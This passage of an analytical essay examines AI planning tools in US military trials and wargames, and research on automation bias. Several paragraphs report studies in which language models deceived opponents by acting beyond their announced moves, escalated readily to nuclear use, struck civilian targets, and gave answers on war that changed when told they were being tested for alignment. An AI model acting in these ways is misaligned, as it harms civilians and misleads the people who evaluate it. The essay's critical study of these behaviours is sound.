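In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three decisions in a trial called MASH. One company's tool identified what could be done about a target, another company's tool ranked the means of doing it, and a third tool built the COAs. Software from the Air Force's research laboratory passed data between them. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, who estimated after a week of practice that a crew that had needed 50 to 60 minutes for one tasking could now do five or six in that time. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the early trends matched the previous trials but that analysis was continuing. The Air Force gave no figure for viability.

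That figure matters more once the steps run in sequence, because a mistake in one becomes an input to the next. Suppose each decision is right 97% of the time, the errors are independent and nobody catches them. Then 91% of plans are sound after three decisions, and about 67% after all 13 in battle management. People would catch some of the errors in practice, but a high score on one step is fairly weak evidence that a chain of them will work.

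Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. Henley's report on it that September, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, again gave no figures for speed or viability. The rules of engagement changed while the crew was working. Ohlund said the experiment had focused on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent chooses. The team was moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" to ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. That is a sensible direction, and the 2025 trials had left such problems out.

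### Why the speed figures differ

The published claims run from five times faster to 400 times faster, mostly because they measure different things.

| Trial | What people did without the software | What happened with it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | No time published | The crew's average decision took a seventh as long | 7 |
| DASH 2, Ohlund's figure | No time published | The software made recommendations faster | 16 |
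| DASH 2, General Claude's figures | 3 COAs in about 16 minutes | 10 COAs in about 8 seconds | 120 per list, 400 per COA |
| DASH 3 | COAs in about 19 minutes | COAs in under a minute | More than 19 |
| MASH | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six taskings in the same time | 5 to 6 |

People took 16 minutes to produce three courses of action (COAs), and software took eight seconds to produce ten. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was 400 times faster by comparing the time per COA, which was 320 seconds for people and 0.8 seconds for the software. But a commander carries out only one COA, so the seven extra ones don't save any time, and the wait for a list fell by a factor of 120.

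Ohlund's factor of 16 is for the same trial, but Ohlund gave no times. It may be an average over all the vendors, while General Claude may have been describing one of the faster tools. The DASH 3 figures don't quite agree either. Ohlund called the software "up to 90% faster", which would normally mean it took a tenth of the time, but going from 19 minutes to under one saves about 95%.

The figures for whole crews, from DASH 1 and MASH, are much smaller than the rest. If a crew spends 50 minutes of an hour-long job drafting options and 10 minutes reading the task, choosing an option and passing on the result, even instant drafting would make it only six times faster. The crew figures are therefore more useful to a headquarters that wants to know how much sooner its orders will go out. Even these may overstate the software's benefit if the crew spends less time checking plans than it should.

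### The conditions behind 97% and 48%

The Air Force designed DASH 3 to be hard for people. Ohlund told Breaking Defense in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the team took the operators outside their normal training, gave them problems involving air, sea, space and electronic warfare, and allowed an hour. Most knew only air operations, and one enlisted airman had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The group that scored 48% also included senior people, but few of its members were working in their own field.

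Everyone, including the software teams, received about 20 pages to read beforehand, ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of defeating a given target. Because the trial was unclassified, the figures were approximate, and operators who knew the real ones had to learn new ones. The organisers also kept the operators busy and under pressure. Ohlund said "the computer does not forget," but the operators forgot or misremembered things.

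The headline figures, including the time of "under a minute", do not account for the work of preparing the data. The company whose tool scored 97% had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts of the briefing into something its algorithm could use. This is skilled work, and somebody would have to repeat much of it whenever the situation produced a new kind of data.

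The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Henley gives no score for the average tool or the best human crew, and doesn't say how many COAs the percentages cover. A fairer test would give a crew its own specialists and familiar data, and compare it with a tool chosen before the results were known. The software might well still win, since memory and arithmetic under pressure are advantages in war, but the gap would probably be smaller than 49 points.

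Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

### What "viable" measured

The Air Force has not published a scoring sheet for viability. According to Ohlund, the COAs covered risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the routes. The invitation to companies, reposted by BidNet Direct, listed speed, correctness, completeness and user experience as measures, along with how many chances to decide a team noticed or missed. A viable COA was therefore roughly one that a force could carry out within its limits. This standard was hard to meet, since people failed it half the time.

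Viability is a lower standard than being a good plan. Sending four fighters and a tanker to protect the drifting ship might be viable, but if those are the only fighters defending an airbase, one commander might refuse and another might accept the risk. Both decisions would count as correct under a viability score. A viable plan can also need more work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", a good basis for further work.

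Another gap is that the DASH 3 simulation couldn't fully represent weather, which had caused the unworkable plan General Claude described after DASH 2. The organisers instead announced closed airfields and delays manually, and the crews had to work around them. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the trials, says weather may be hard to write code for. So the rise to 97% doesn't show that anyone had fixed the problem with infrared weapons and cloud.

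These problems were not ill-structured in the Army's sense. Professionals may disagree about which base should take the diverted aircraft, but they agree that the aircraft need somewhere to land. The briefing stated the commander's intent. As Simon would have expected, somebody had structured the problem before the software started. The invitation to companies shows that the tool received the main effect to achieve and the forces that would achieve it. It then had to add the supporting actions and put everything in order.

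The strange signal comes closest to an exception, because experts might disagree about what it was. But the crew's task was to collect intelligence on it, and they could plan a flight without first deciding what it meant.

The problems were unfamiliar, which is different from being ill-structured. A jamming task may baffle an airman who has never worked with jammers but be routine for an electronic warfare officer. An ill-structured problem would still lack structure even if every specialist worked on it.

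DASH 3 is still important evidence, because most of what it tested was medium-structured, as is a great deal of military planning. The software drafted whole plans for problems with many workable answers, and the best tool did this much better than trained people. That is a good reason to let software write the first draft of such a plan, but not to let it decide what the plan is for.

### Why Donovan failed where other tools did well

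The Army's experience seems to suggest the opposite. In late May 2025, staff at the Army War College's Center for Strategic Leadership used Donovan, the tool from the Taiwan exercise, in a week-long wargame at the operational level. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan couldn't do some basic planning tasks. When users asked for movement times, it guessed a plausible answer from its data instead of calculating one. It couldn't reason about geography, which made its movement tables even worse. It also didn't retain earlier rounds of work unless users managed its memory.

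These results and the Air Force's can both be right. Donovan was a general language model with no built-in means of calculating, and its users expected it to support a whole staff for a week. Programmers had two weeks to build the DASH tools for one decision, with the battle managers beside them and the data in tables. At least some of the tools calculated routes and fuel. The two groups also measured different things. The Air Force counted the COAs that passed, while Wilcox and Pfaff describe the kinds of failure they saw and give no error rate.

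COA-GPT falls between these cases. It used a general language model and did well on a map, but it had little spatial reasoning to do because the researchers had written out the coordinates of the bridges and the game engine moved each unit to its assigned destination. When they added a picture of the map, the plans scored lower on average than plans from text alone, until human comments raised the scores. The picture version ran on a different model, GPT-4 with vision, so the picture itself may not explain the lower scores. Still, the result is consistent with what Wilcox and Pfaff saw and with Colonel Bell's objection about three-dimensional space.

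As with the wrong movement times at Fort Polk, the remedy is software that actually calculates. Wilcox and Pfaff also ask for it, but Donovan didn't get it in time because the programme that paid for the licences couldn't pay for further development. Current models routinely write and run code, so a planner in late 2026 has much less excuse than Donovan had for guessing a travel time.

A harder problem is that the map may leave out what matters. An aircraft's route depends largely on distance, fuel and the reach of enemy missiles, which all fit in a table. A tank company's route may depend on whether a field is still wet or whether a farm bridge will hold 70 tons. If the database overstates the bridge's weight limit, a program may route the tanks over a bridge that can't hold them. The DASH results are therefore better evidence for air operations than for a battalion defence, and the Army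 will need its own trials on ground that soldiers have checked on foot.

### Optimising what a computer can count

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) fears that planners will judge plans by whatever a computer can count. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, compares COA-GPT's score to the American body count in Vietnam. Territory meant little in that war, so the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units inflated the figures to please their superiors, and even accurate figures would not have shown how long the enemy was willing to go on. Gallitelli cites a later study by General Douglas Kinnard, in which only 2% of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure.

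COA-GPT's score has a similar bias. It may rank a plan that destroys the enemy's units by attrition above one that bypasses them and makes them irrelevant. It gives every unit the same value, whether it is a scout or the last reserve, and leaves out civilians and the operation's legitimacy. Gallitelli warns of "tactical overfitting", in which software produces plans that are perfect for the simulator but fail outside it.

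The comparison with Vietnam is only partly fair, because a simulator's casualty counts aren't falsified to please a general. Goecks and Waytowich also reported friendly losses separately from the total score, which showed that COA-GPT was wasteful of friendly forces. Gallitelli accepts that planners need numbers, for example to check whether a force is large enough for its task, and values the ability to compare dozens of COAs when a staff would otherwise have time for two or three. Problems arise when people choose plans or buy software based on the score alone.

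A company that wants a contract could misuse the DASH measures in the same way. It can produce more solutions by moving each take-off time by a minute, and raise its viability score by never suggesting anything bold. The requirement that COAs differ clearly from one another is meant to prevent this, but the Air Force hasn't said how different the 6,000 solutions of DASH 2 were.

Most of the work on an ill-structured problem is choosing what to measure. If a staff had asked an AI tool for ways to "fix Ramadi" and scored them by insurgents killed and districts entered, the general assault that MacFarland's superiors had ruled out would probably have ranked first.

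## Testing plans against an enemy who adapts

A viable COA can still fail because of how the enemy responds to it. Staffs look for such failures in COA analysis, the fourth step of the MDMP, mainly by wargaming. One officer plays the friendly force, or Blue, and another, usually from the intelligence section, plays the enemy, or Red. They go through the plan in turns of three moves: action, reaction and counteraction.

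In the invented river defence, the brigade might move its reserve to the northern crossing. Red sees this and shifts its main attack to the south. Blue then sends attack helicopters south to gain time while the reserve drives back. The staff records the time and losses each move involves and the decisions the commander will face. They may discover that the plan needs the reserve in two places at once.

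Staffs usually prepare at least two enemy courses of action (COAs) to test a plan against, the most likely and the most dangerous. As Park and colleagues point out, a plan depends heavily on the enemy COAs the staff anticipates, so a mistake in anticipating them carries over into the plan.

### How the best plan becomes the worst

How good a COA is depends on what the enemy does, as a small game shows. The brigade can put its reserve at the northern or the southern crossing, and the enemy can attack at either. The table gives the brigade's chance of holding the river for three days in each case, using invented numbers.

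| | Enemy attacks north | Enemy attacks south |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve in the north | 90% | 20% |
| Reserve in the south | 40% | 70% |

The southern bank is open, so the brigade usually loses there without its reserve. Steep banks in the north delay an attacker and give the reserve some time to arrive. But the best road leads to the northern crossing, and the staff expects the attack there.

If the enemy attacks in the north as expected, the brigade has a 90% chance of success with its reserve in the north and a 40% chance with it in the south. But an enemy who anticipates the northern position will attack in the south, which cuts the brigade's chance to 20%, compared with 70% if the reserve were in the south. Moving the reserve south for good doesn't solve the problem, because an enemy who anticipates that will attack in the north and leave the brigade with a 40% chance.

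The brigade can do better by making its choice unpredictable, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. If p is the probability that the reserve is in the north, the brigade's chance of holding is:

- against a northern attack: 90p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 50p
- against a southern attack: 20p + 70(1 − p) = 70 − 50p

The two are equal when p = 0.3, and the chance of holding is then 55% wherever the enemy attacks. So the reserve should be in the south 70% of the time, even though the staff expects the attack in the north. For the enemy, the same calculation gives a 50% chance of attacking at each crossing. The 55% chance of holding is well below 90%, but the enemy can't reduce it even by learning the probabilities.

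A commander fights this battle once and is unlikely to choose the reserve's position at random. In practice, mixing means hiding the choice and not following the same template every time. Software can make this harder, because if a program always ranks the same COA first for the same inputs, an enemy with a similar program can predict the choice. But a commander who knows that the enemy is already committed to the north should choose the 90% option.

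The game is also limited to two positions. If the staff finds a central position from which the brigade holds 60% of the time against either attack, that position beats the mixed strategy. Finding such an option is probably the most useful thing a wargame can do.

In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) measured how much a stronger opponent matters in 50 synthetic scenarios. They kept each Blue plan fixed and had a program draw Red plans at random. Blue won 46 of the 50 simulated fights when Red used the first plan it drew, but 41 when Red drew eight and used the highest-scoring one. The researchers then had five programs propose Blue plans, tested these against Red's replies and revised the best two, and Blue again won 41.

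The experiment scores each side's plan separately and compares the scores, so Red gains by having a better plan, not by finding the weak point in Blue's. It also didn't test a language model, but it does show that a plan's success rate means little unless the tester reports how hard the enemy was trying.

### A language model as umpire

Wargaming by hand is slow, so staffs often play only a few turns. Thirty-two officers at the US Army's Command and General Staff College tried using a language model as the umpire on 12 November 2025. The umpire decides what happens when the two sides' moves meet. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes the exercise, in which a joint task force tried to reopen sea lanes that a peer enemy was blocking with missiles.

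The officers entered each unit's task, purpose and grid square in a spreadsheet. An operator sent the rows to the model, which also had the scenario, doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and tables of hit probabilities. The model returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, new positions, remaining supplies and what each side had discovered. The officers spent 60 to 90 seconds checking this, corrected it and started the next turn.

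Groups using the model completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand completed one or two. The nine turns seem to be the total for two groups of 16, in which case the gain per group was smaller than it appears. In the sixth turn, the model identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the officers planning supply had missed. This is a good use of the tool, since people under pressure easily lose track of fuel consumption across many units.

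The article also claims that hundreds of random repetitions within each turn made nine turns equivalent to 900. This is wrong, because repeating a missile exchange 100 times shows how much luck affects the result of one pair of moves, but not what would happen if the enemy made a different move.

The model also tended to favour Blue. The officers had to raise the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated its missile salvos, and earlier versions of the system had shown an unacceptable bias towards friendly forces. A biased umpire defeats the purpose of a wargame because a weak plan will seem to survive. The officers could correct the bias only because they had some idea of what the enemy's missiles should do. Instructors and students who took part wrote the article, and they strongly favour adopting the method.

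A second study at the college, which Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* described in February 2026, found that the bias may come from giving the model too much detail about friendly actions. The staff wargamed two COAs. For the first, they gave the model a detailed list of every friendly action, and its results consistently favoured Blue. For the second, they ran two copies of the tool in parallel, one with the detailed list and one with only the main effort and key tasks. The staff found the results from the shorter version much more realistic.

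The instructor and students who wrote the study think that too much detail restricted the model's reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the long prompt described Blue's actions in much more detail than Red's. Describing both sides in equal detail would help separate the two explanations.

A related experiment suggests that better models alone won't remove the problem. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested 22 language models as referees in a tabletop role-playing game, where players tried to talk their way past the rules. Neither newer models nor models that reasoned explicitly were reliably better at resisting persuasive language. A staff that describes its plan enthusiastically may unintentionally influence its umpire in the same way.

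In the third turn of the college's wargame, three friendly (Blue) companies had to fix more than five enemy (Red) companies, or keep them from moving elsewhere. The model left Blue with 75% of its combat power and Red with 40%, which the staff thought was far too optimistic. When they asked for the reasoning, the model's answer cited fully effective air support and artillery. The staff had assumed that both would be marginal but hadn't said so. They reran the turn with different levels of support.

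| Air support | Artillery | Blue combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

Blue loses 10 points with weak artillery alone and 5 with weak air support alone, but 20 with both, so the effects aren't additive. The reruns showed only that the model's answer changed in a sensible direction when the inputs changed. They didn't prove that its original logic was sound, contrary to the study's conclusion. Nobody compared the 75% with a real battle or a validated simulation, and each case was run only once, so the results don't show how much the answers vary by chance.

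The exercise exposed an assumption the staff hadn't known they were making. It also raises some doubt about the study's rule that a human "gut check" should be the final test of realism, because here the gut feeling rested on that assumption.

### GenWar and the limits of many runs

*GenWar Sim*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, relies less on a language model's guesses about combat. It connects language models to an established military simulation called AFSIM. Players describe their moves in ordinary language, and AFSIM calculates the physical results. Donovan had no such simulation and guessed its movement times.

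Johns Hopkins APL announced a GenWar Lab in October 2025. Army Times reported that it would open in 2026 and that AI agents would play staff advisers or enemy leaders. APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) says the laboratory also wants to automate much of the design and setup of games. The hope, according to RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025), is that a commander who used to ask for three plans could test thousands of variations.

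A simulation can use physics to calculate whether a missile reaches a ship, but not whether the enemy commander fires it or keeps the launcher hidden for another day. If an AI agent makes that decision and has one habitual style, 1,000 runs will test the plan against much the same enemy. In the river game, a Red player that always attacks in the north would make the worst plan look good on every run. The value of running many games quickly therefore depends on how language models behave as opponents.

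### Language models as players

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the main comparison with experts. In the study, 214 people with backgrounds in national security, divided into 48 teams, played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The teams advised the US president over two moves, choosing from 21 possible actions in all. Their decisions included whether to open fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. Three OpenAI models simulated teams playing the same game.

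GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on only 10 and GPT-4o on only 9, so the more capable models were further from the experts by this measure. All three chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than people did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon select targets automatically.

The models were worst at portraying different kinds of people. Teams of simulated pacifists behaved much like teams of simulated "aggressive sociopaths", and their discussions were implausibly harmonious. This is a serious defect in a Red player, which has to represent a particular commander.

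Even in 2024, the evidence didn't support a general claim that AI is more aggressive than people. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* found that in another Taiwan Strait simulation, the human players kept escalating while the AI played defensively.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with groups of MBA students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so the second-round figures are close to what random choices would produce.

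The drop after the first round is partly an artefact, because the simulation with the highest agreement, about a wildfire, had only one round and so raised only the first-round average. Still, agreement was lowest in the Arctic scenario, a contest between rival states. The models' explanations emphasised cooperation and stability and seldom included reasoning about how to beat an opponent.

Models do reason about opponents when the game rewards winning. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when little was at stake, but often went further than announced once the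 crisis turned nuclear. A staff that wants a deceptive Red player could therefore use a current model.

The same models were much worse at detecting that an opponent had changed. GPT-5.2 was passive in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but it won 75% of games with one. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead at turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Gemini wrote that an opponent's repeated bluffs might hide a real attack, but predicted a milder move. Critics who call machines "linear" have this kind of extrapolation from past patterns in mind.

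Payne's models also escalated readily. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%, and no model ever chose any of the eight concession options. By contrast, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found that eight models chose nuclear use in under 2% of their answers about escalation. The study, by CSIS and Scale AI, collected about 380,000 answers to questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios.

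Part of the difference comes from counting games rather than answers. A player with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon each turn would use one in about 28% of 16-turn games. The rest probably comes from the setting, because Payne's models were trying to win a long contest while Jensen's answered one question at a time. Neither study had human players for comparison.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. On escalation, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff that wargames a COA once against such a model sees only one of several enemy responses it might have produced. Models also chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, a gap that may reflect real differences in policy.

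A model's choices can also become more harmful over a long game. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air conflict among six invented nations, using GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. Each simulation had 14 turns, and each nation chose three actions per turn from a list of 30. At least one nation struck a purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in 16.7% of Gemini's simulations, about a third of GPT-4o's and 66.7% of LLaMA's. For strikes on civilian targets and on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, the average estimated civilian deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

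Half of the 30 actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and the study had no human baseline. The casualty figures come from averages of a few past attacks, so they are useful only for comparing models. Still, the rise over time gives a staff reason to check the tenth turn of a machine-run wargame at least as carefully as the first.

A model may also behave differently when there are signs that it's being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start a war under various conditions. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. Probability of success was the most important factor for 17 models without that sentence, while civilian casualties were the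 most important for 12 models with it. Real exercises seldom include such an explicit hint, but a model that plays Red as if its ethics were being tested would make a plan look safer than it is.

It's unclear whether newer models have narrowed the gap with experts, because none of these later studies had experts play. The newer models clearly reason in more detail about deception and credibility than the simulated teams of 2024 did. But Solopova and colleagues found low agreement between models and students, and Jensen and colleagues found that models gave inconsistent answers. Even a model that matched American experts perfectly could be a poor substitute for a Russian or Chinese commander. A better test of a Red player would be whether it finds weaknesses in a plan that experienced officers had missed but recognise as real.

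### Deception, jamming and scarce data

An enemy can also distort the information that a headquarters gives its software. War on the Rocks notes that decoy formations and false signals can mislead a staff that defers to its software, even if the enemy never tampers with the software itself.

In the river game, suppose that in four out of five past exercises the enemy brought bridging equipment to the crossing it then attacked. A drone now spots such equipment in the north. A program that starts with equal odds for a northern and a southern attack will put the chance of a northern attack at 80%. It will then calculate that the brigade has a 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% chance of holding if the reserve goes north, against 46% if it goes south. If the equipment is a decoy and the attack comes in the south, a brigade that sent its reserve north has only a 20% chance of holding. The arithmetic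 is correct, but it relies on a pattern that held only because the enemy in those exercises had no reason to fake it.

More data would help less here than in most uses of AI. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* warns, as Johnson does, that combat data are scarce and open to enemy deception. It adds that the placement of sensors skews the data. It also separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which there are no accurate models. Better software can improve an estimate of when a column will arrive, but there will always be some uncertainty about what the enemy will do.

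Jamming can also make a battle look quieter than it is, because the units in the heaviest fighting may be the first to lose contact, leaving a program to rely on reports from the rest. If the network fails completely, the picture at headquarters goes out of date without looking any different. A staff therefore needs to see how old each report is and which units have stopped reporting, as well as be able to plan without its tools.

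Wargames would be a good place to practise this. Neither staff college account describes giving the umpire false reports or withholding some, but both would be easy to do. Red could place decoys in some turns and jam half the friendly units in others, and the staff could measure how long anyone took to notice.

### Why China wants AI to support its officers

The risk of deception is greatest where officers are least able to question the software. The People's Liberation Army has asked developers for decision-making software for battalion and company commanders. According to War on the Rocks, Chinese procurement documents describe such software partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. Since about 2015, Chinese military media have used the phrase "five incapables" for commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational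 decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises.

This is a reasonable motive. If a commander often misjudges situations, even mediocre software could improve the average decision, particularly on well-structured problems such as scheduling and movement. But a commander who can't judge a situation also can't tell when the software is wrong about it. War on the Rocks therefore expects Chinese headquarters to be attractive targets for deception. This prediction is plausible but untested, and it would apply equally to an American headquarters that had cut too many of its experienced officers.

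## How people check machine plans

Officers who use planning software have to find its mistakes, some of which are much easier to find than others. At Fort Polk, a section chief could catch an invented phase line by comparing the draft with the division's order. Finding a wrong travel time takes a calculator. The hardest mistake to find is a false assumption that the plan never states, because there is nothing on the page to compare or recalculate.

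Suppose software drafts a plan for the brigade's river defence in which the reserve drives to the northern crossing in 40 minutes. The distance, the vehicles' speed and the arithmetic are correct. But the plan assumes an empty road, and the brigade's own supply convoys use that road every night. An officer building the plan by hand would have had to choose a road, and might have asked who else was on it. Someone checking the finished plan has to ask what must be true for the reserve to arrive in 40 minutes. The road must be clear, the tanks fuelled, the crews awake and the order audible through the jamming. The list has no end, so the checker has to guess which items are worth checking.

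Anchoring makes machine plans harder to check, because the first proposal biases all later thinking towards it, whoever wrote it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, can then lead people to keep a plan even after somebody has found the fault in it.

### The Pacific wargame of July 2025

Wilcox and Metcalf saw both in a wargame about the Pacific at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. The players were on a course for staff officers of theatre armies, the headquarters that run the Army's forces across a region. One team could use Donovan, but the organisers discouraged its use at first because of what had happened in earlier experiments. When the organisers allowed it, still early in the game, the team immediately asked Donovan for a solution.

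Donovan's plan looked valid but did not account for resource limits. The team worked from it for thirty minutes before realising it was flawed. Even then, one member deferred to the tool, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team adjusted late and nearly lost the game as a result.

The thirty minutes look like anchoring, because the players were staff officers who knew that forces and supplies run out. The remark is a clear case of automation bias, because the team already had the contrary evidence. Donovan's approval carried very little information, because the tool had ignored the limits when it wrote the plan.

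This was one team in one game, and no other team received the same flawed plan from a human colleague, which might have taken just as long to sort out. Most of the team apparently did accept that the plan was wrong, so the check worked. But it took half an hour, and in a real headquarters the battalions might have been moving by then.

### How often people follow wrong advice

The largest experiment on the question used a much simpler task. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten real ones, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify it. They gave an answer, usually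 received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

How often people changed their answers after AI advice varied with their background in AI. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The differences are modest, and the estimates include every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they show how much people relied on AI but not how often they were wrong to do so.

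Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases and the comparison group in 9.0%.

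Those percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. The figures for wrong advice alone are more useful to a headquarters. After adjusting for skill at the task and background in AI, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases, and conclude that distrust is more common than blind trust. This result is less certain. The paper describes counting only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the person, but the totals are close to the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice, so this filter may not have been applied. If it wasn't, a cadet who had already given the right answer and heard the AI agree would count as having rejected correct advice, because the answer didn't change.

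Training may explain the cadets' better result, but other differences may too. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. The gap in how often the two groups followed wrong advice remained after adjusting for practice scores. The public also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Horowitz told Defense One, in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

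The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the label was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random. A headquarters can make the same mistake if it trusts a tool because of tests that left out the conditions the headquarters now faces. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research that found people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

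Everyone in these experiments had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas the team in the Pacific wargame asked for Donovan's plan straight away, so its members may have had no answer of their own to defend. The 8% and 18% are therefore probably low estimates for planning, where the fault is also harder to see than the shape of a tail. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) reports that people accept 60% to 80% of automated recommendations even when these are demonstrably wrong, but it doesn't describe the experiments behind this much higher figure.

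Both too much trust in automated systems and too little have led to accidents. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 CSET report by Kahn and colleagues, compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. In 2003, Patriot units were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an organisation that used the automatic settings by default. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. A commander who simply tells staff to be more sceptical of software may prevent accidents like those involving Patriot but cause one like the Vincennes shootdown.

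### When a person and a machine do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tests whether human review improves a machine's work. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine tests of accuracy, quality and error, it expresses every difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

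People and AI together did better than people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. That loss was 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing among set options. On tasks that involved creating something, they did 0.19 better than the better of the two alone, though that gain could be due to chance.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. If the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54 compared with leaving the AI alone. One group of researchers had found both outcomes with the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI:

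| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI has got it wrong. People who can't recognise a fake review also can't tell when the AI has misjudged a review, so they overrule it when it is right.

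These experiments mostly predate chatbots. In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis*, an update on generative AI for which AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most experimenters never measured the AI by itself. The team checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, but a similar result from an almost entirely different set of studies is good evidence that the problem didn't disappear with better models.

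The update found that people and AI worked better together when they divided the task into parts, which only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had tried. This correlation comes from very different studies, so it doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the gain.

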